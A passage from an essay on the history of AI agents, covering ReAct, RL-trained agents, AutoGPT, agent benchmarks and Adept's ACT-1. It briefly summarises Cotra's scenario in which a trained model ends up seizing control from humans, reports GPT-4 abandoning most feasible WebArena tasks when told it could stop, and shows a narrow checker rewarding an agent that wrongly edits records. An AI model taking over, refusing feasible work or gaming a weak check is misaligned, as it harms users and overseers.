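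The last row is the best evidence for this, because performance collapsed in all four models. Missing information may explain some of the failures, since an example about putting something on a shelf doesn't show the model the command for heating food. But the researchers also gave GPT-3.5 Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two there. Success fell from 52% to 9%, even though the task only required repeating commands already shown. It's hard to describe a system that fails like this as having reasoned about the task. The result also contradicts the ReAct team's claim that performance was robust to the choice of prompt, which the gap between 48% and 71% had already made questionable.

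The evidence against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Replacing them with uninformative text cut the score of Claude 3 Opus, the best model under standard ReAct, from 34 tasks out of 60 to 18. GPT-4's score rose from 14 to 22, but with so few tasks that could be luck. The result from moving all the thoughts to the start is evidence against mixing reasoning with action, but not against reasoning itself, since the thoughts are still there. Household tasks also suit that arrangement because most of the useful advice can come first ("check the cabinets, then take the bottle to the toilet"), whereas in a Wikipedia search the next query often depends on what the last page contained.

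The critique also didn't test a plain action-only prompt, so it didn't repeat the comparison behind ReAct's main claim. The closest prompt it tested included failed actions but no advice. All three GPT models did better with that prompt than with standard ReAct, which fits poorly with ReAct's claim.

In the top row, GPT-4 solved 23% of the tasks with ReAct's own prompts, although the older PaLM had averaged 57%. Verma and colleagues saw this as more evidence of brittleness. Another possible reason is that developers had tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for conversation, while ReAct's prompts read like a document for the model to continue. Either way, whether a prompt produced good actions depended on details that had little to do with the task. The study tested one game with models that weren't specifically trained for it, so it shows how fragile prompted reasoning was in 2024 but not what training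 could achieve.

### From prompts into training

By then, developers had begun to move the format out of the prompt. For the June 2023 release, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise when a request needed an outside function and to write the tool call in a fixed structure. In *OpenAI*, a blog post published the same day, the software developer Simon Willison described this as effectively the ReAct pattern with models fine-tuned to carry it out. His description is right about the actions, but OpenAI's announcement didn't mention any training in the reasoning between them.

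*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) trained models on both reasoning and actions. It followed up a suggestion made in *ReAct*, and Yao and Karthik Narasimhan worked on both papers. The team fine-tuned weaker models on 500 successful HotpotQA traces written by GPT-4. GPT-3.5's score rose from 31.4% to 39.2%, and the score of a small version of Meta's Llama 2 rose from 14.8% to 26.2%. When half the searches returned a random result, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5's score fell by two points, compared with almost nine for the prompted version.

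Fine-tuning had limits. GPT-4 with a prompt scored 42%, still higher than fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and it scored 45% when it reasoned without searching. Training on HotpotQA also did little for performance on question sets with a different style, such as yes-or-no questions. When Chen and colleagues added other tasks to the training, performance on dissimilar tasks neither improved nor got worse. So in 2023 there was good evidence for fine-tuning but little that training on many tasks would produce a generally better agent.

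OpenAI next used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, a 2026 essay by Lin, a former lead of the Qwen models, credits o1 with showing that developers could directly train models to think. But o1's thinking was mostly for questions in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI extended the method to action with deep research, an agent that spends five to thirty minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). The company trained it by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, and reported that it had learned to plan a search, backtrack and change course in response to what it found. ReAct's prompted model had failed to do these things when it got stuck. Deep research learned even basic skills such as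 clicking and scrolling from this training, according to OpenAI's safety report.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, deep research scored 26.6% and o1 scored 9.1%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because deep research ran on a newer model and could browse the web and run code. OpenAI also admitted that the agent sometimes invented facts, might not distinguish authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

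In April, OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) described two general models trained through reinforcement learning to use tools and to decide when to use them. Developers could also choose to preserve the model's reasoning around its tool calls, which improved performance. ReAct's rule that a thought stays in the context had thus become a setting in a commercial product.

Before Josh Tobin worked on OpenAI's deep research, he built agents at a start-up in the usual way, with a person drawing a flow chart and language models making the decisions at certain points. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, he said such agents were quick to prototype but broke down in real use, because nobody could foresee every situation and the models had never been trained for the decisions they had to make. His colleague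 Isa Fulford still favoured flow charts for predictable work, and Tobin thought firm rules, such as which database an agent must never touch, belonged in ordinary code. Both were promoting a trained agent, but these exceptions make their account more believable.

### Prompted and trained agents on the same tasks

A fairer test holds the model and the tasks fixed and changes only the method. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) did this with small open models from the Qwen family on ALFWorld and WebShop, two of the benchmarks used to test ReAct.

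Their training starts with the model attempting the same task eight times. Each attempt τ earns a reward R(τ), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the simplest version, its score for training is

A(τ) = R(τ) − mean(R),

where the mean is over all eight attempts. If two succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including its thoughts, and everything in the failed ones less likely.

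Judging every action by the result of the whole attempt is crude, because a failed attempt can contain good moves. Feng and colleagues also compared actions that the model took from the same situation, such as the same page of search results. For example, in one attempt the model might open the wrong product, go back, open the right one and buy it, while in another it goes on to the next page and never finds the right product. If a reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay (an invented rate), opening the right product two steps before the purchase is worth 0.90, opening the wrong one four steps before is worth 0.81, and going to the next page is worth nothing. The model learns from this comparison as well as from the result of the whole attempt.

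| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain prompt | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReAct prompt | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, older reinforcement learning method (PPO) | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Feng and colleagues' method (better of two versions) | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.3% | 35.9% |

ReAct's prompt still roughly doubled the small model's success rate, but training raised it much further. After training, a model small enough to run on a good home computer beat a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time. PPO, a training method from 2017, achieved most of this gain without the new method. On WebShop, the trained model also passed the 59.6% that expert humans scored in 2022, if the two set-ups are comparable.

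Looping, which had been a problem for ReAct, also became less common. Early in training on ALFWorld, more than a fifth of situations were visited ten or more times across the agent's attempts, which Feng and colleagues took as a sign of invalid actions and repetitive loops. Later, most situations were visited six to eight times, or about once per attempt.

These agents still wrote a chain of thought before each action, as in ReAct. Feng and colleagues didn't train a version without thoughts, so their results can't show how much the thoughts contributed. The results also don't answer Verma and colleagues' objection, because the agents practised on the same six types of household task used in the test, and a trained model may depend on that resemblance as much as a prompted one does.

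Work from 2026 has strengthened the finding. *TAPO* (2026) raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success on WebShop to 77.9% by changing the training further, and again found that reinforcement learning worked much better than prompting. *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026) still uses ReAct as a standard example of prompting, but it takes baseline figures from Feng and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm the gap.

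By the end of 2025, the ReAct team had been right about reinforcement learning and about training beating prompting. They were less accurate in expecting progress to come from more human-written examples. FireAct's examples came from GPT-4, and Feng and colleagues' method needs only tasks and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. People still matter a great deal in choosing the tasks, and the deep research team regarded the quality of its training data as critical.

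### Yao's explanation

By 2025 Shunyu Yao, ReAct's lead author, was at OpenAI, which listed Yao as a core contributor to deep research and a contributor to o3. Yao had therefore helped make the prediction come true, and Yao's essay that year, *The Second Half*, tries to explain why reinforcement learning had previously done so little for language agents.

In 2019, Yao had used it to train a model based on GPT-2 to play text games. The model needed millions of steps to improve at one game and learned nothing that carried over to the next. People do much better at a new game because they can reason, for instance, that a dungeon is dangerous and one of the locked chests may hold a weapon.

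In classical reinforcement learning theory, adding thoughts to the possible actions looks like a terrible idea. Yao compares it to choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. A random pick is worth half a million on average, but it is worth nothing if infinitely many empty boxes are added. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, since no thought wins the game by itself. But a model trained on a large part of the internet doesn't pick at random. Its training data included many examples of people thinking through problems, so it tends to write thoughts that help it choose the right box afterwards. On this view, reinforcement learning had lacked the knowledge that comes from language training and the option to think before acting, and the choice of algorithm mattered least.

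Yao concedes that this explanation is incomplete, but it fits the evidence that PPO worked well once researchers applied it to a good enough language model. The essay's larger claim is that one recipe now works across software engineering, mathematics and control of a mouse and keyboard. Feng and colleagues trained and tested within the same games, so their results can't support this claim. It rests mainly on the performance of the large laboratories' general models.

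*The Second Half* also points out that AI had won gold medals in mathematics and programming contests without much visible effect on the economy. Yao suspected that the tests were part of the reason. In these tests the agent usually works alone, while a real customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. The tests also treat every task as separate. An engineer gets faster as she learns a company's code, but a coding agent in 2025 could fix many problems in the same code without becoming more familiar with it.

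## AutoGPT and the attempt to get autonomy from a loop of prompts

The 2022 systems could be read as evidence that an agent needed little besides a strong enough language model. ReAct had made PaLM act with a handful of worked examples, so a better model might need only a goal, some tools and a loop. Yao and colleagues didn't hold this view, since they expected training to work better than prompting. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks anyone with an account who was willing to install some software could try the idea at home.

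### How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT on March 30, 2023. In the original demonstration, the agent's goal was to develop and run businesses that would increase the user's net worth, according to *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a Latent Space newsletter article from that spring.

AutoGPT is a scaffold, and it leaves the model's weights alone. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Dan Chen of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital spent an afternoon with the code and described the loop as a modified version of ReAct's. One pass goes roughly like this:

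1. The scaffold sends the model the user's goal, a list of permitted commands and as much of the history as fits in the input.
2. The model writes its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, all in a fixed format.
3. The user approves the command, types a correction, or lets the next several steps run without approval.
4. The scaffold runs the command, which might search Google, write a file or execute code that the model has just written.
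5. The scaffold saves the result and starts again.

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces one such step. The user wanted a to-do list website built with Vue, a programming framework. The model's output contained a suggestion to check for a newer version of Vue, the reason that the latest version would have the latest fixes, a short plan, the word "None" under criticism, and a request to run a Google search.

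GPT-4's input could hold about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, so older steps dropped out. AutoGPT kept them in a vector database so that it could bring relevant ones back. Such a database stores each text as a list of numbers, which lets software find texts with similar meanings. Chen thought an ordinary file would have worked just as well. Xiao agreed that the database was overkill, because a run rarely produced as many as 10,000 entries.

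BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima first shared on March 28, was built around a task list. *What is BabyAGI?* (Belcic and Stryker) describes a cycle in which the model carries out a task, adds new tasks based on the result and reprioritizes the list. One version had 105 lines of code, according to its README. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima's original didn't carry out its tasks on the internet. Other developers soon added that ability.

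### What people expected in the spring of 2023

AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars in a week on GitHub, the site where developers share code. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, it passed 100,000 on April 21, giving it more stars than the programming language Go. A star is a kind of bookmark, so these numbers measure curiosity and are weak evidence of use.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering" in an April 2 post that the newsletter Everyday AI reprinted. He compared a call to a GPT model to a single computer instruction, which programmers can combine with others to make a program. Latent Space called autonomous agents the fifth "killer app" of generative AI. It also ranked ReAct-style prompting above specially trained systems such as Adept's ACT-1, arguing that engineers could write software around an existing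 model faster than they could fine-tune one. Kahn suggested that the free agents might threaten Adept, which had raised $415 million.

People were more careful about reliability. Latent Space thought that agents in 2023 were about where self-driving cars had been in 2015, and that reliable planning would probably need better models. Sequoia Capital left open whether agents were a lasting shift or a passing moment. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, saw an "exciting opportunity" but wanted to know how robust the agents would be once the public gave them unusual tasks. None of them promised a dependable agent within months. Their boldest claim was that clever prompting would beat training as a way to build agents.

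### What users found

Chen compared the agents to new business-school graduates, who are good at describing plausible solutions and poor at carrying them out. Asked to plan a daughter's birthday party, AutoGPT tried to open a file called "daughter_preferences.txt", which didn't exist. When an agent got an authorisation error while trying to read a tweet, it didn't work out that it might need to log in.

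Many users also reported loops, and some had left AutoGPT running overnight only to find it still stuck in the morning. This was the same failure that Yao and colleagues had found in ReAct, but now each repetition cost money. Xiao estimated the bill from OpenAI's prices, assuming that each step used all 8,000 tokens:

6,400 × $0.03/1,000 + 1,600 × $0.06/1,000 = $0.288.

At 50 steps, which Xiao considered typical for a small task, that comes to $14.40. The true cost would often have been lower, since early steps don't fill the input. But AutoGPT had no way to save a successful method and reuse it, so someone who had paid for a Christmas recipe would have to pay again for a Thanksgiving one.

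*AutoGen* (2023), which introduced another agent framework, reported trouble getting AutoGPT to follow instructions on simple web tasks. Controlled tests are better evidence than this report or users' stories, because AutoGen's developers had a stake in the comparison and users tend to share the most entertaining failures.

### Controlled tests

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested different models in the same AutoGPT-style loop. It used the simulated shop and household from ReAct's tests and compared the results with those of small models that other researchers had trained to imitate successful runs.

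| Model | WebShop, 50 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 in the loop | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in the loop | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in the loop | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna, an open model, in the loop | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation-trained model, for comparison | 22.7% | 30.6% |

GPT-4's lead on WebShop is less than one purchase in 50, although the imitation-trained model was allowed five times as many steps. GPT-4 bought something in 68% of the tasks, and about a third of those purchases fully matched the request. These scores are also below the 40% and 71% that ReAct had reported for the older PaLM. ReAct's prompts showed whole tasks from start to finish, while Yang and colleagues mostly showed how to use each tool. This may explain part of the gap, which the extra planning and self-criticism didn't close.

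*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT itself. One co-author worked at AutoGPT, so the paper seems unlikely to be biased against it. The benchmark has 466 questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer, each with a single short answer that software can check. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten and need several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps.

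| System | Level 1 correct | Level 2 correct | Level 3 correct | Minutes per question, Levels 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 and 0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 and 0.12 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

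AutoGPT answered about 5% of all GAIA questions correctly, and GPT-4 alone about 4%. On Level 2, AutoGPT answered one of 245 questions correctly and took longer than people did. Mialon and colleagues called its results disappointing compared with plain GPT-4 even on Level 1, although it scored slightly higher there in their own figures. They suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings caused the poor results. GPT-4 did much better with plugins, but a person had chosen suitable ones for each question, which is a fair part of the task.

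Two other benchmarks from 2023 tested similar loops without AutoGPT's additions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built a working online shop, discussion forum, code-hosting site and shop-management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. One task was to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map and add it to a file in a code project. Software checked whether the agent had achieved the intended result. The best GPT-4 agent, which wrote out its reasoning before each action, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging just under two minutes per task.

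The agents were sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to stop if a task looked impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, and its overall score fell to 11.70%.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux command line, databases, a card game and ALFWorld. GPT-4 came first in six of them. It completed 78% of the ALFWorld tasks but only 42.4% of the command-line tasks and 32% of the database tasks, and the paper concluded that even GPT-4 wasn't yet a practically usable agent. Across all the models, agents most often failed to finish because they ran out of turns or kept repeating themselves. That happened in 67.9% of the runs that searched a large store of facts, though this figure includes many models much weaker than GPT-4.

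### How errors add up

Zhou and colleagues noticed that copying one named code project could be straightforward while copying every project belonging to Facebook was harder, even though it mostly meant repeating the same operation. Each repetition is another chance to fail. If steps succeed independently with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, and setting pⁿ to one half gives the length at which a run is as likely to fail as to succeed:

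n = ln(1/2) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

| Success rate per step | Steps to reach even odds | Chance of completing 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | about 13 | 8% |
| 99% | about 69 | 61% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 95% |

On this model, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right would nearly always fail Xiao's 50-step tasks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes tasks about ten times longer feasible. Agents can therefore go from useless to useful fairly suddenly, even if their success rate at individual steps rises by only a few percentage points. Researchers now often measure task length by how long the task takes a human, and call the length at which an agent succeeds half the time its time horizon.

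The formula underestimates an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five errors (an invented rate). Only 1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the agent has even odds of completing a task of 69 steps instead of 13, not counting the steps spent on repairs. GPT-4 with plugins already did some of this on GAIA, rewording searches and backtracking after poor results.

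The formula is too optimistic for an agent stuck in a loop. If the same command has failed five times, the sixth attempt has less than a 95% chance of succeeding, because the context is now full of that command. Steps also differ in difficulty. A website that requires a password the agent doesn't have will stop it whether the rest of the job takes five steps or fifty. So we can't reliably infer AutoGPT's reliability per step from its score on GAIA.

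### Model, scaffold or training

AutoGPT's failure has three obvious explanations: the model was too weak, the scaffold was badly designed, or nobody had trained the model to act. A test by Yang and colleagues supports the first. With the same loop, success on ALFWorld rose from 7.5% with GPT-3.5 to 48.5% with GPT-4.

But the scaffold also mattered a great deal. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores on the 300 GAIA questions whose answers aren't public. AutoGPT got 5% and another GPT-4 agent, FRIDAY, got 24%. On WebArena, *WebOperator* (2025) lists 15% for a basic GPT-4 agent, 35.5% for a more elaborate one and 45.7% for an agent using GPT-4 Turbo. Developers can adapt their software to a public benchmark's websites, so the gain on ordinary users' tasks was probably smaller.

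Results on ALFWorld show how hard it was to separate a model's ability from the setup in which it was tested. GPT-4 solved 23% of the tasks in the study by Verma and colleagues, 48.5% in the AutoGPT-style loop and 78% in AgentBench. The three groups used different prompts and didn't all use the same tasks, so the differences aren't entirely due to the scaffold. Still, anyone who saw only one of these numbers would have badly misjudged what GPT-4 could do. Better scaffolds also had limits. FRIDAY answered only 6% of the Level 3 questions, and the 45.7% on WebArena was still far below the students' 78%.

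The best evidence for the third explanation is that reinforcement learning improved Feng and colleagues' small model far more than a ReAct prompt did. Yang and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2023. When GPT-4 was given the five actions that an imitation-trained model ranked highest at each step, its success rate on WebShop rose from 24% to 32%, even though the other model was no better at the task. Chen had also proposed fine-tuning models on records of agents' runs, and hoped that the next generation of models would close the remaining gaps in logic.

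### Newer models in simple loops

Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023, a month before the GAIA results appeared, and AutoGPT is still available as open-source software. Stronger models later allowed a better test of the idea behind it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 165 GAIA questions, using two general-purpose scaffolds. Some of the results are below, with the average cost per question.

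| Scaffold | Model | Correct | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude Opus 4, high reasoning setting | 64.8% | $4.04 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning setting | 64.2% | $0.74 |
| Open Deep Research | GPT-5, medium reasoning setting | 62.8% | $2.18 |
| Open Deep Research | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | $0.67 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | $0.45 |
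| Open Deep Research | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | $2.52 |

All of these scores are far above AutoGPT's 5%. Better tools for reading web pages and files may explain part of the difference. Some answers may also have leaked into training data, since the answers to these 165 questions have been public since 2023. But the gap is so large that tools and leaks probably don't explain most of it.

GPT-4.1 scored almost the same in both scaffolds, which suggests that the choice of scaffold had become less important. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two scores differ by 27 points, which is a reason for caution, but its reasoning setting changed along with the scaffold. General scaffolds had also caught up with more specialised systems. Early in 2025, *AutoAgent* (2025) listed several of these with scores between 50% and 64% on GAIA's public questions, and by October a general scaffold with one good model matched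 the best of them.

We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from larger or better models and how much from training in tool use, because developers had by then made that training part of building a model. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that tool-use training accounts for a good deal of it. The enthusiasts of 2023 were therefore right that a simple loop could be enough, but wrong to rank prompting above training. Even so, at the end of 2025 the best of these agents still missed about a third of the questions, while people missed 8%.

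*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) attributes agents' unreliability on long tasks to their architecture. It argues that neither prompting nor scale will solve the problem, because agents treat their environment as something to query when they should be working inside a lasting workspace. Yet the results it draws on include GPT-4's 14% success rate on WebArena, which is weak evidence about the models of 2026. AutoGPT also had a workspace where it could save files and code, and it still couldn't finish long tasks reliably.

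In March 2026, Karpathy was again running a model in a loop. Fortune (2026) described "autoresearch", a set-up in which an agent adjusted the training code and initial settings of a much smaller AI model. Karpathy expected every leading laboratory to do the same on a larger scale, which would be more complex but "just engineering". The agent's goal was much narrower than increasing someone's net worth. It had only 630 lines of code to work on, and after each change it could retrain the small model to see whether the change had helped.

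## ACT-1 and the plan to train one model to use every program

Adept wanted to train a model to act, and eventually to train it on every program people use. Half a year later, AutoGPT's enthusiasts instead expected developers to build agents by writing software around an existing model. David Luan, who co-founded Adept in January 2022 and was its chief executive, had previously led engineering at OpenAI and language-model research at Google.

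Luan wanted agents to use the same screens as people. He argued in *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, that hardly any real task has an API (a way for one program to operate another) for every step. He compared his approach to building humanoid robots, which can work in places designed for humans. An agent that uses ordinary screens can also learn from recordings of people at work.

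### What ACT-1 saw and did

ACT-1 was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3 and PaLM. A Chrome extension gave it the visible part of a web page in what Adept called a custom "rendering", which was meant to work across websites. The model could then act on the page's interface elements, such as buttons, links and text boxes.

This gives the model fairly few options at each step. A page with 60 elements gives it 60 options, whereas a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels has about two million points to click on. SayCan's robot also chose from a list, but its developers had to supply every skill, while ACT-1's list came from whatever page was open. But the model can probably act only on what the rendering captures. If a page draws a map as a single picture, the model might have nothing useful to click.

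Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes a video in which a user asked for a house in Houston for a family of four, on a budget of $600,000. ACT-1 adjusted the settings on Redfin, a property website, until a match appeared. In other videos it worked in a spreadsheet, looked up a fact online, and did a job that would normally take a person at least ten clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. Adept said ACT-1 could correct a mistake after one piece of human feedback.

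Adept had sped up the videos and gave no success rates. A system that works 60% of the time has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of producing at least one clean recording in three attempts, so even a mediocre system can easily produce a good video. In 2024, Luan made a similar complaint about the many agent demonstrations that followed ACT-1, which he said worked 60% of the time when people tried them. He gave no figure for ACT-1 itself.

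Adept seems never to have published the technical post it had promised. Its blog has posts up to August 2024 on its later models, its funding and faulty hardware, but none that explains how ACT-1 worked. Luan acknowledged in 2024 that the company hadn't announced much of its work on agents.

### The four claims

In more detail, the four changes that Adept expected "a few years from now" were:

1. Most interaction with computers will use natural language instead of graphical interfaces, which will soon seem "as archaic as landline phones" do to smartphone users.
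2. Beginners will become power users without any training. Anyone who can put an idea into words will be able to carry it out, whatever their expertise.
3. Documentation, manuals and FAQs will be for models, not people. Nobody will search forums to find out how to do something in Salesforce or Figma, because the model will do that work.
4. AI teammates will speed up breakthroughs in all fields, including drug design and engineering.

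For the second claim to hold, the agent must know a program's advanced features and be reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, because a beginner often can't tell whether an advanced operation has gone wrong. The fourth claim is the vaguest, since Adept didn't say how much faster the breakthroughs would come.

### How outsiders received it

Observers had little to go on besides the videos, and most of them responded to the idea. Jack Clark (2022), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI that Adept was betting that people would mostly talk to computers and a model would translate their words into precise actions. The Algorithmic Bridge cited ACT-1 and SayCan as signs that ten years of attempts to build agents might be starting to succeed. That November, John McDonnell argued in a post reprinted in New Savanna's *The near future of AI is action driven* (2022)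 that the "true power" of language models would come from letting them act in the world.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, was less impressed and called it "very much just a cool demo". That was a fair description of what Adept had shown. The enthusiasts were mostly right about where the field was going, but they could have reached that view without ACT-1.

### Cotra's model at a keyboard

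Two months before ACT-1, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a more ambitious model of the same general kind. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) imagines a company called Magma training a model called Alex to do scientific research from a desk, where it would send email, use design software, write code and join calls as a human researcher does. Cotra wrote the scenario to argue that such a model would probably end up seizing control from humans if its developers took only basic precautions, but it also describes fairly exactly how someone might build the model.

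In Cotra's simplified setup, Alex receives an image of the screen and produces keystrokes. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person would do after seeing the same things. Finally, Magma uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on a wide range of tasks, with rewards from human judges or automatic measures such as a game score. Cotra thought a team with enough money, computing power and human labour could start right away, because developers had already used each of these techniques to train leading models.

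Cotra thought slower progress was more likely than this scenario, with different models specialising in different work and learning much of it on the job over many years. The scenario was her guess at how developers would build an extremely powerful AI if they managed it soon.

Cotra's account of the form an agent would take has held up better than ACT-1's design. By 2024 Adept had moved to models that read the screen as an image, and Latent Space's host said that most of the agent companies he followed were doing the same. Cotra also gave reinforcement learning its own stage, while Adept's announcement mentioned human feedback but not practice by trial and error. She deserves only modest credit for the order of the stages, because WebGPT had already gone from prediction to imitation to reinforcement learning in 2021. She extended that sequence to everything a person does at a computer.

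### From start-up to Amazon

Adept had raised $65 million by April 2022, according to an announcement by one of its investors, *A Human-Centric Path to AGI* (Motamedi, 2022). In March 2023 it raised another $350 million. Some of its later work went into improving its agents' ability to interpret images. Luan recalled that in early 2023 there were no models for images and text that Adept could really use. Researchers had trained most of them on photographs of things like cats and dogs, so Adept put together its own collection of charts, tables, invoices and screens.

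In October 2023, Adept released Fuyu-8B, a small version of the model behind its product, and in January 2024 it announced the larger Fuyu-Heavy. Adept didn't train the public Fuyu models on its own collection of office material.

The product was much narrower than the plan. Adept sold it to companies for automating particular routines. Their employees supervised several runs at once and took over the ones that failed. One routine sent out a real truck, and Luan pointed out that an agent with a 60% success rate would waste a lot of drivers' time. He said the company had no capacity left for new customers in the first quarter of 2024.

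That June, Amazon hired Luan, four other co-founders and some of their colleagues, and licensed Adept's technology, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported. The rest of Adept continued without them, and in August it introduced a special language for customers to build web tasks for its models, a different approach from having them type a request into a text box.

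Amazon built a San Francisco lab around the people it had hired, and in March 2025 the lab released Nova Act, a model and toolkit for agents that work in a web browser. Luan left in February 2026. In his departure post, quoted in CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*, he said Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major ...".

There is some evidence for the part about people. The technology news site GeekWire found that four of the five co-founders who joined Amazon had left by then, with two at Meta and one at Databricks. But that doesn't cover every major laboratory, and a job at Meta doesn't show that someone drives its work on computer use. Luan also had a reason to emphasize his influence, because he was announcing that he was about to "cook up something new".

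### Why copying clicks isn't enough

In Alex Heath's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, Luan said that training a model to predict text is a form of behavioural cloning, because the model learns which word usually comes next without learning why. This works well for chat, but an agent has to know what its actions will cause. Borrowing a comparison from Andrej Karpathy, he said nobody would teach an agent tennis by having it spend 99% of its time watching videos and 1% playing.

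Suppose 500 people record themselves entering a customer's new phone number. Each of them searches for the customer, opens the record, clicks "Edit", types the number and saves it. A model trained to copy them is then asked to update Anna Bergman's number, but opens Anna Berg's record by mistake. In the recordings, people always clicked "Edit" after opening a record. The model does the same and overwrites Anna Berg's number. Nobody in the recordings had opened the wrong record, so the model was trained on no examples of someone going back.

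Small slips can therefore do a lot of damage. Let ε be the chance of a slip at each step of a task with T steps. If the agent never recovers, because every later page is unfamiliar or misleading, a slip spoils half the task on average, so the agent can expect to spend roughly εT²/2 steps off course as long as εT is small. An agent that always gets back on course at the next step spends only about εT steps off it. The exact figures for a 2% chance of a slip are:

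| Length of task | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, recovery at the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 steps | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 40 steps | 12.8 | 0.8 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the trouble for the agent that recovers, but more than triples it for the one that doesn't.

More recordings can help if they include recoveries from mistakes, and people can correct an agent while it works, as they could with ACT-1. But both require someone to foresee or witness each kind of mistake. Luan also said that a failing agent often stopped without giving a wrong result, so an employee could finish the job. The case of Anna Berg's phone number is more worrying because the agent reports success.

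At Amazon, Luan's group built simulated versions of programs such as Salesforce, accounting software and medical record systems, which it called gyms. The model proposes a goal, attempts it and receives a reward if it succeeds. In the phone-number example, it might open Berg's record in some attempts, notice the name and go back. Those attempts succeed, so training makes that behaviour more likely. Mistakes in the simulation don't erase real customers' phone numbers. Much of the practice is on basic skills. Amazon's January 2026 article *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes drilling agents in the simple, boring interactions that longer tasks depend on.

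Luan likened this to the way DeepMind's system learned Go by playing against itself. Office software is less suited to this kind of training, because Go has a clear winner and there is no equally clear test of whether a customer database is well kept. For example, a program that checks only Bergman's record would give full marks to an agent that changed both women's numbers.

Luan had wanted to train agents by both imitation and trial and error before he moved to Amazon. In 2024, while still at Adept, he called behavioural cloning a "giant shortcut" past the slow learning of earlier reinforcement learning systems, and said the next step was to combine human demonstrations with self-play and reinforcement learning. On leaving Amazon, he said his team had scaled up training recipes invented at Adept and had done new research on reinforcement learning. Adept published too little for outsiders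 to tell how much it had already trained its agents by trial and error before the deal.

### Wrong, early or short of money

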